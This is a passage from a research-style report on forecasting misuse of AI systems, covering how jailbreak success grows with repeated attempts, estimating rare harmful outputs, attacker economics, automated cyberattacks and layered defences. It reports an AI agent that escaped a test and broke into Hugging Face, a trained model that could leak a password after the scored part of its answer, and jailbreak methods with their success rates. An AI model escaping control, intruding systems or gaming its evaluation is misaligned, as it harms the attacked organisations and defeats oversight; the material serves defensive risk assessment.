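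Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had already explained such curves in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For any single request, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as in the simple formula. The average over many requests shrinks far more slowly, because a small fraction of very hard requests accounts for most of the remaining failures. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law such as N^(−α) appears only if the distribution of success probabilities follows a power law near zero. One model in their data, Llama 3 8B, had no such power-law tail. The attack broke every request within the number of attempts allowed, and the share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law.

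The effect of this variation depends on how attackers choose their requests. If they pick a new request at random for each attempt, the chance of at least one success depends only on the average p, and the simple formula still works. If they keep trying the same request, their chance of at least one success is lower than it would be if p were uniform. A developer who applies the average rate to one particular dangerous request may therefore overestimate the risk.

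A common shortcut instead underestimates risk. Testers try each request 100 times and use the observed success rate in the simple formula as if it were the true probability. If a request never succeeds in those 100 attempts, its estimated probability is zero, so the forecast risk stays at zero however many attempts attackers make.

Feng and colleagues compared their method with this shortcut on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges, which are programs that decide whether an answer is harmful. Both methods used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The shortcut's predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and their method's by 1.66. For example, an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly changes letters had a true success rate of 92.6%, according to one judge. The shortcut predicted 77.2% and the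 new method 89.4%.

Nine of the method's twelve predictions were too low, mostly by a point or two, and the largest error was six points. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these does.

A test with few attempts can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the letter-changing attack did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt but was ahead by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the attack model. A developer who tested each request only once would have focused on the less dangerous attack.

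Published success rates are also hard to compare if the attacks had different numbers of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one attack got a single answer per request while another could run five searches of up to five rounds each. The second attack therefore had up to 25 tries, which could explain part of any advantage it showed.

The law itself is also disputed. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent isn't fixed. Across 400 harmful requests, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli's alternative assumes fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta distribution does. Fitted on up to 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, it estimated the share of requests for which every attempt had failed to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small open-weight models, while the Beta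 law was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

If Biroli is right, a developer who relies on a fixed exponent will overestimate how many requests a model will keep refusing when an attacker persists. That would fit the slightly low predictions of Feng and colleagues. However, most of Biroli's tests added random noise to the model's internal form of the text, which an ordinary user can't do. A smaller test that changed letters at random supported the same structure.

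Biroli also identifies a limit of every method of this kind. Once an attack has broken nearly all the requests in a test set, the rest of the curve describes only the hardest one. Other researchers had reported that the number of unbroken requests starts to fall exponentially at that point, and Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. A developer with 400 test requests has no direct evidence about requests harder than all 400.

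### Forecasting the worst of many queries

After release, a system also receives many more distinct queries than its developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how dangerous the worst of these queries will be, even if no test query has produced a failure. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

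For a sample of 1,000 queries, the method works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and keeps differences between tiny probabilities visible.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
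4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these shares. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line for many distributions.
5. Extend the line to one query in 100,000. The score there is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers.

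The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low in 72%. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give the developer false reassurance.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the remaining forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Because all the probabilities were small, even these misses averaged less than two percentage points. In a smaller test that generated full answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

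The same fitted line also gives an estimate of the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds if the model answers each of them once. The estimate is 1 minus the product of the queries' chances of failing, which is the simple formula with a different p for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. A developer who fixes only the few worst queries may therefore leave most of the risk in place.

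Responses to real users' prompts have been harder to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of such prompts. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60.

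A forecast can be too low because the sample lacks a rare kind of query. In another of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If the sample contains none, a line through its highest scores describes only the ordinary prompts. The line is also wrong if the true curve bends upwards beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a substance from the same instruction, so their samples were probably less likely to miss an important kind of query.

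Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures lie close to the line predicted from a small sample, instead of changing the forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They tested language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might learn to score well without becoming safer. In their password game, for example, a model could learn to leak the password later in its answer, after the part that is scored.

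### Measuring very small probabilities

All these forecasts depend on estimates of small probabilities, which are slow to get by direct sampling. A tester needs about 10,000 answers on average to see a one-in-10,000 failure once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a statistical technique called importance sampling to get similar estimates from 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

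To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, researchers can first make a less safe version that gives them more often. They then weight each harmful answer from that version by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the less safe version would. If the less safe version gives an answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model fails. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

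Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can greatly underestimate the risk from repeated attempts. They sent five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When it answered each request 10,000 times with its usual randomness, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

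Some of that increase could come from the judge's mistakes, because the formula for at least one success also gives the chance of at least one mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Olmo's result suggests that this judge was more accurate, because even if all of Olmo's 18% were mistakes, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. That rate would account for only 18 points of Llama's 74%, although the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

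Other judges are much less reliable. In a human audit of one of Biroli's experiments, only 14% of the answers one judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge. A developer who counts rare failures should have people read a sample of the flagged answers before using the rate in a threat model.

The probability p of a harmful answer also depends on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective as an attack. In one case, the most harmful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to about one in 700. A developer who measures p for one wording therefore learns little about p for the wordings that real users will type.

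With enough rewordings, the worst case may still be predictable. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. They split the rewordings at random, though, so most requests in the second group had near-copies in the first. Predicting the effect of a new kind of request would be harder.

Researchers have since tried methods that don't require building a less safe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for measuring individual rare events precisely. It treats forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues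 as a complement, better suited to predicting when failures will appear at scale.

Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues' method relies on the model's internal signals. The email company could use either method because it runs the model on its own servers. A company that uses a closed model through another developer's service would have to ask that developer for the estimates.

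### Attackers who adapt and queries that change

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't change their approach in response to the model. They acknowledge that real attackers may break both assumptions. Feng and colleagues' law treats attempts on a request as independent, and Biroli's model explicitly excludes attacks that improve step by step.

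Adaptation can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a one-in-a-million chance of success and makes 1,000 attempts. If the attacker learns nothing, the chance of succeeding at least once is 0.1%. If the chance per attempt doubles after every 100 failures, the overall chance is about 10%. A test that includes only independent attempts would miss nearly all of that risk.

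A forecast can become less accurate when the kinds of query change, even if nobody is adapting. In their password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample only from the mildest kind of prompt and the deployment set from the other kinds. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training method improved the forecast about as much as before, but only because they could sample the later prompts during training. An email company preparing for next year's attacks can't do this because it doesn't have those prompts yet.

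Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast as new queries arrive. This helps when use changes gradually. But the email company's 2,000 invited testers are a poor sample of its five million customers, because the company is unlikely to have invited a criminal.

### Whether attackers grow in proportion to users

The simplest way to forecast the number of attackers is to assume that a fixed share of users is malicious. User numbers are fairly well documented. According to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 700 million in August, more than four times as many as a year earlier. CTV News reported 900 million for late February 2026, and Sacra gives 1.2 billion for early November.

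The number of attackers is much harder to find, though developers do publish how many accounts they ban. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

Changes in the number of attackers alone are unlikely to explain why bans fell by more than a third and then rose sixteenfold within a year. Anthropic's August 2025 page mentions only violations of its usage policy, while its 2026 pages also mention its terms of service and its rules on where people may use its products, so the later figures may include more kinds of violation. Better detection would also raise the count, as would attackers opening many accounts each, which the companies that copied Claude's answers did. Some bans are also mistakes.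 In the first half of 2026, users appealed against 398,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

Reports of a single kind of misuse are easier to interpret. When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material or child endangerment on its platforms, it reports the case to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

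In the first of those years, reports rose 79-fold, far faster than users. In the second they rose 1.7-fold, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 1.8-fold between March 2025 and late February 2026. The second year's growth is consistent with a constant share of users being malicious, but the first year's isn't, unless most of that jump came from better detection or new features. The 2026 figure is about one report for every 7,000 weekly users. This ratio doesn't measure the share of users who offend, because OpenAI may file several reports about one person and can report only what it finds.

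For most other misuse there is no comparable count, partly because the purpose of a single request is rarely clear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an attack. A count of attackers would therefore either miss many of them or include many honest customers, depending on how strict it was.

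The malicious share of users may also rise when a product opens to everyone, because invited testers are unusually well behaved. It may rise further as the product becomes popular and therefore a more valuable target. Attempts by outsiders can grow with the number of users even if the number of attackers stays the same. If the email company grows from 2,000 customers to five million, a criminal who writes to every customer makes 2,500 times as many attempts.

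The forecast depends heavily on the assumed share of users who are attackers. If the 10 attackers at launch were all among the 2,000 testers, a constant share would mean 25,000 attackers among five million customers, instead of 200. At 5,000 messages each, they would make 125 million attempts a week, and about 125 messages would get through instead of one.

The company can avoid part of this problem by forecasting total attempts directly. Its logs record hostile messages whether or not it knows who sent them, and the formula requires only their number and their chance of success. The count will still omit hostile messages that the filter did not detect. Reading a random sample of what got through may not reveal them, because if only a few in a million are hostile, even a sample of 100,000 may not contain one.

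## How automation changes the cost of attacking

An attacker who wants money will go on sending hostile messages only while they earn more than they cost. One more attempt pays when

chance of success × takings from a success > cost of the attempt

An attack is worthwhile only if the target is worth more than the cost of each attempt divided by the chance of success. If each attempt costs $200 and 1% succeed, the attacker spends $20,000 per success on average, so the target must be worth more than that. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to $2 at the same success rate, the threshold falls to $200.

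How many targets this adds depends on how their values are distributed. Wealth roughly follows a Pareto law, in which the number of targets worth at least v is proportional to 1 ÷ v^a. If the exponent a is 1, lowering the threshold from $20,000 to $200 makes 100 times as many targets worthwhile. An exponent of 1.5 makes it 1,000 times as many, and 0.5 only ten times. The law can't hold for arbitrarily small values, because the number of targets is finite.

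The total value of the targets worth attacking grows much less than their number. With an exponent of 1, the targets worth between $200 and $2,000 have the same total value as those worth between $2,000 and $20,000, and the same holds for every tenfold band above. Suppose the richest target is worth $20 million, and an attacker who could profitably attack only targets worth over $20,000 can now attack those worth over $200. The attacker can then reach five bands instead of three, which hold 100 times as many targets but only two-thirds more value. Law firms would still hold much of the money that thieves could reach through the email assistant, but nearly all the customers worth attacking would be ordinary people.

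A government that wants one dissident's mail may pay far more than the mailbox would sell for, so the rule does not predict whom it will attack. Lower costs mainly let such an attacker target more people on the same budget.

### Why most possible attacks never happened

In 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explained this by the cost of attacking. Some attacks, such as spam, are scalable: reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Others take effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

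Mass attacks reach far more people than tailored ones for the same money. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, the same money would have paid for 386 tailored attempts at one hour of minimum-wage work each, so the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many people. In one experiment, 72% of people fell for a targeted phishing email and 16% for a generic one, but that 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for a 900,000-fold difference in reach. Even light personalisation was too expensive for the spammer. The average email earned $0.000008, so a 4.5-fold increase would have justified spending less than $0.00003 more per message.

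Attackers who tailor their work therefore need victims who are unusually valuable and easy to recognise. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so such an attacker ignores nearly everyone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) adds that an attack must be profitable on average, and that a few anecdotes of success don't show that it is. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

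Recognising a profitable victim is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) showed that the attacker then needs a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. A mammogram, which doctors have refined over decades, is about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a patient with cancer than for one without. A test that good would improve the attacker's odds only from one in 10,000 to about one in 690.

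Then the attacker has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank cannot reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limited this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords, which would also explain why stolen bank credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

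Data on real attacks support part of this account. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that the fixed cost of building an attack would lead mass attackers to delay exploiting new vulnerabilities, prefer easy ones, and use only one per version of a program. Records of two million attack signatures matched these predictions. A company could therefore leave many vulnerabilities unpatched and escape harm, as long as attacks stayed expensive to build.

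### What language models change

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will make it less expensive to attack obscure software and to tailor attacks to each victim. The paper models an attack's value as the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building the attack. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to build than one on a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers concentrated on popular software. For the same reason, they treated all victims alike, for example by locking everyone's files and demanding a ransom. A language model can examine obscure software and read each victim's files without taking up a person's time, so attackers could profit from both kinds of attack.

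Carlini and colleagues spent $270 having a model search for vulnerabilities in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported problems in 54 of them, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The search therefore cost $90 per serious vulnerability. An attacker would have to earn at least nine cents from every user of a vulnerable extension to recover that cost, which Carlini and colleagues judged was not yet profitable. The $270 also excludes the work of checking all 54 reports by hand.

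That last cost has since fallen. In a test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned known vulnerabilities into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did so 181 times, according to figures quoted by Willison. When a model builds a working attack, it also confirms that the vulnerability it reported is real.

The price of a single attempt can be misleading. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in about 1,000 runs costing under $20,000 in total, or under $20 per run. If that flaw was the only useful result, the cost per success was also under $20,000. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that even low success rates stay profitable when attempts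 are cheap enough. This is true only for targets worth more than the attacker's cost per success. If software lowers the cost of an attempt from $200 to $2 but also lowers its chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, a target must be worth at least $2,000 to justify the attack, instead of the $200 that would be enough if the success rate had stayed at 1%.

A language model does not make a tailored attack scalable in Herley's sense either, because each additional victim still costs money to read about and write to. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A cheap model found about twice as many passwords as conventional software did, for $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. Only an expensive model reliably detected that one employee was having an affair, which a blackmailer might use, and running it on all 150 employees' mail would have cost several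 thousand dollars. An attacker could afford to spend tens of dollars per mailbox on executives, but not on the general public. But prices were falling quickly. One small model had become better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price.

Cheaper reading also makes it easier to choose victims, though mainly after a break-in. An attacker who has not yet seen someone's mail still has to guess who is worth attacking. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats this as a problem of false positives, which gets worse as good victims become rarer. A language model might find better signs of a good victim in public information than a person would, but in Herley's example they would need to be several hundred times better.

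The cost of turning access into money has changed least. In another of Carlini and colleagues' tests, a model used about $3 of computing to operate a bank's website and fill in a $500 transfer. The real bank asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients on a second device or channel, so the model alone would not have been enough for a thief. Extortion paid in cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but the victim still has to decide to pay.

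Suppose that cashing out costs the attacker $300 per success, mostly to pay money mules. With a 1% chance of success, the smallest worthwhile target is worth $20,300 when an attempt costs $200, and $500 when it costs $2. The number of worthwhile targets rises about 41-fold, instead of 100-fold. Even if attempts were free, attacking a target worth less than $300 would lose money. Successful attacks can also lower the takings, because stolen goods lose value as more thieves offer them for sale. Herley's 2010 paper describes this effect for hijacked computers and stolen credentials.

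### Counting computation instead of attempts

Attacks on AI models also differ in how much computation they use. The attack success rate at N counts all attempts equally, although one attempt may take a single answer from the model and another more than a hundred calculations with it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use, estimated as twice the number of the model's parameters multiplied by the length of the text in tokens. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations for an answer of 250 tokens.

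A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests for which an attack has succeeded so far against the average computation spent per request. The computation includes the operations used by the attacked model, by any model that wrote the attacks, and by a judge that checked the answers. Each request was attacked between one and ten times. Results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, show why it is useful to measure computation as well as success.

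| Attack | Requests broken within ten attempts | Average computation per request when half had broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 94% | 23 trillion operations |
| Another model rewrites the request | 97% | 39 trillion |
| Mathematical search that needs the model's weights | 73% | 400 trillion |

Counting only attempts would show a developer that the search is the weakest of the three attacks, but not that it also takes about 17 times as much computation as templates. When another model rewrote the requests, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was easier to break than the original with a small amount of computation and harder with a large amount. A test with one fixed number of attempts would have shown only one of these results. Even with extra safety training, some subjects still took little computation to attack. Breaking half the requests in the category that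 needed the most computation took about five times as much as in cybercrime, which needed the least.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that a larger model helps mostly against attacks that need a lot of computation. Going from the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion raised the computation needed for the search 20-fold, but for templates only 2.8-fold. Part of this gap arises because they count the judge's computation, which is the same whatever model it checks. By their formula, the judge must account for most of the computation in the template attack on the smallest model. An attacker who could recognise success with less computation would find a larger difference between the two models.

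The study suggests that making attacks expensive could deter attackers as effectively as making them fail. At the model sizes tested, attacks cost too little for that. The mathematical search took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, that is at most ten cents per request, compared with a cent or less for templates. The difference would matter to an attacker who needs a million different answers, but not to one who needs a single answer worth $1,000. Measuring cost is therefore better for ranking attacks than for showing that a model is safe. The study's measure also leaves out other expenses, such as replacing banned accounts, and the study did not include attacks designed around a particular defence.

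### Automated attacks seen so far

The evidence that attackers have begun to automate consists of individual cases and reports from victims, which researchers cannot simply add up. In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyberespionage operation that it had disrupted. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the targets' systems, broke into them and analysed what they found. This single case shows that such an operation is possible, but not how many others there were, because Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models.

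A year later, on 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agents built on software for red teams (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency described automated attempts against many internet-facing services in quick succession, and said some of these attempts caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC gave no number, and some of the rise could come from victims getting better at recognising such tools or more willing to report them.

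The NCSC found that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability, but the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. This fits Carlini and colleagues' argument, since cheaper labour alone was enough to produce more attacks. It does not yet confirm their prediction that attackers would move on to smaller victims, because the NCSC did not publish the victims' sizes. The European Commission is one reported victim of Artex, the tool the NCSC considered most prominent. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

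The most detailed count comes from an attack that no human directed. In July 2026, the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test spent four and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. lucavauda reports that investigators recorded 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. That is nearly three actions a minute. The whole attack could count as one attempt or thousands, so a threat model that limits attempts has to define the term. For the email company, one message is a natural unit. For an agent exploring a network, actions per day may be more useful, because each action gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder.

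Attacks on AI systems themselves should be counted separately. Hugging Face is an AI company, but the agent broke into its ordinary servers and did not try to jailbreak a model. The copying of Claude's answers was aimed at a model, and Anthropic could count the exchanges in its own records. In a third group of cases, attackers buy access to models illegally. The NCSC named illegal resellers as one reason automated attacks are cheap. When an attacker uses stolen access, someone else pays the model's developer, so a threat model based on published prices will overestimate the attacker's costs.

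The email company could use decoys to count automated attacks on its assistant. It would connect the assistant to several thousand invented mailboxes and publish their addresses where software would collect them. No honest person has a reason to write to these addresses, so the company could examine every message instead of searching for a few hostile ones among millions. Decoys would show the growth of mass attacks but would miss an attacker who chooses a particular victim and writes only to them.

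### Which defensive costs fall too

Defenders can automate as well, and the arithmetic of layered defences favours them. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) supposes that a target has n layers of defence, that each fails against a given attack with probability p, and that an attack must beat all of them. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is

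1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten weak layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. Keeping the chance that low against a million attacks would take 25 layers, so two and a half times as many layers would offset 200,000 times as many attacks.

Effective layers help even more. In the email company's attack tree, the approval rule alone offset a hundredfold fall in the price of a message. But the formula assumes that the layers fail independently. If the company adds a second filter built on the same model as the first, a message that gets past one may well get past both. If a tenth of the messages that pass the first filter also pass the second because of a shared flaw, the second filter reduces successes by at most a factor of ten, however well it performs in its own tests.

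Lohn also models attackers who learn. Once an attacker beats a layer, that layer stays beaten until the defender detects the attacker and repairs everything. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, 100,000 separate attackers together have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one undetected break-in. Doubling the detection rate would cut that chance to about one in 100 million. By the same formula, halving the rate to 2.5% would make a break-in practically certain.

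If a threat model assumes that attacks will be detected, it is therefore risky to leave that assumption undated. The NCSC says that today's attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, but that future ones may not be. Lohn's result would not cover an attacker who practises on an open-weight model at home, because that practice carries no risk of detection. Lohn's model also leaves out attackers who share what they learn.

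Automation lowers several defensive costs about as fast as it lowers the attacker's. A company can use the same models to search its own code for vulnerabilities and to attack its own filters every night. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should go further and build agents that carry out whole attacks in closed test environments, to predict which weaknesses criminals will use. Lohn expects AI to help read alerts too, which would let defenders set more sensitive alarms. According to lucavauda, an automated system at Hugging Face connected the signs of the July break-in but rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call.

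Automation has reduced the work of attacking more than the work of repairing vulnerabilities. After their test of browser extensions, Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable ones. One replied and fixed the problem, and the rest did not answer. Larger organisations have the opposite difficulty of too many fixes at once. The Record reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned them to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers many old flaws in quick succession and everyone has to install the updates quickly. A model can draft an update in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines.

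Automation may make investigations more expensive, because somebody has to examine the traces left by every failed attempt. OpenAI used three million processor hours to study the July incident, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. Lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 cost of the search for the OpenBSD flaw, a ratio of 350 to 1. The two events are unrelated, so the ratio is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence. Most of Hugging Face's subsequent improvements were cheap and ordinary, such as replacing credentials and limiting what each one could access.

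Mistakes are the hardest burden to remove through automation. An attacker can tolerate an agent that fails 999 times in 1,000, but a defender's mistakes harm honest people. Suppose the email company's five million customers each receive 20 emails a day. A filter that wrongly blocks one honest message in 1,000 would block 100,000 a day, and a second filter with the same error rate could nearly double that. Defenders therefore can't add layers as freely as Lohn's formula allows, as Lohn acknowledges. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

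Lohn points out that defenders can also slow an attack down by requiring a person's approval, limiting the speed of transfers or locking accounts, and that faster computers do not shorten a fixed delay. The email company could hold the assistant's first payment to any new recipient for 24 hours. If customers cancel four out of five fraudulent payments in that time, and the thief has to pay a mule $300 for each payment, cancelled or not, the smallest worthwhile target rises from $500 to $2,500. Cheaper computing alone could never bring it below $1,500. The drawback is that honest customers would have to wait a day the first time they pay someone.

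## How strong an attacker to assume

Software lowers the cost of an attack as much for a student as for an intelligence service, but only the intelligence service can also bribe an employee, tap a phone line and keep trying for years. So a developer that knows what an attack costs still has to decide which attackers its product should withstand. Many developers do this by grouping attackers into tiers by capability.

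### Five tiers and the security to match

A common starting point is the five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, used them to classify the operations thieves might run to copy a model's weights. The figures below are rough upper limits.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
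|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure | Criminal syndicates and industrial spies, but also insiders, who have less money and much better access |
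| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and a state's power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so one government can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The steps between levels are uneven, with the budget growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

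RAND matched each attacker tier with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, with weaker assurance at the higher levels. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL4 system can probably stop most ordinary state operations. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most top-priority state operations.

To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 routes to the weights and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for each tier of attacker. It then put defences against a route in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, so the levels depend on what attackers could do in 2024. If a new tool makes a route feasible for amateurs, the defence against that route belongs in SL1, even if RAND's list has it in SL3.

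The scores also apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many operations. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95% of OC4 operations. If a state runs ten of these operations against the same company in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. A threat model is therefore incomplete if it includes an attacker's tier but not the number of operations.

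Higher levels are much more expensive than lower ones, and also more disruptive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same tiers to the know-how behind AI models. They found that the two lowest levels impose little burden, while the two highest would probably change how a company works, for example by restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They also found that several routes, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, are open even to OC1 attackers. These routes depend on the defender's mistakes, so a company that prepares for spies can still lose its secrets to a hobbyist this way.

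### Attackers who don't fit on one scale

RAND's scale assumes that people, money, time and skill rise together, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) instead rates six attributes separately. Zhang had developers of open-weight models in mind, because they cannot take a model back if they learn after release that they assumed the wrong attacker.

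| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into existing products | Does what the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Infrastructure | Whatever is publicly available | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
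| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

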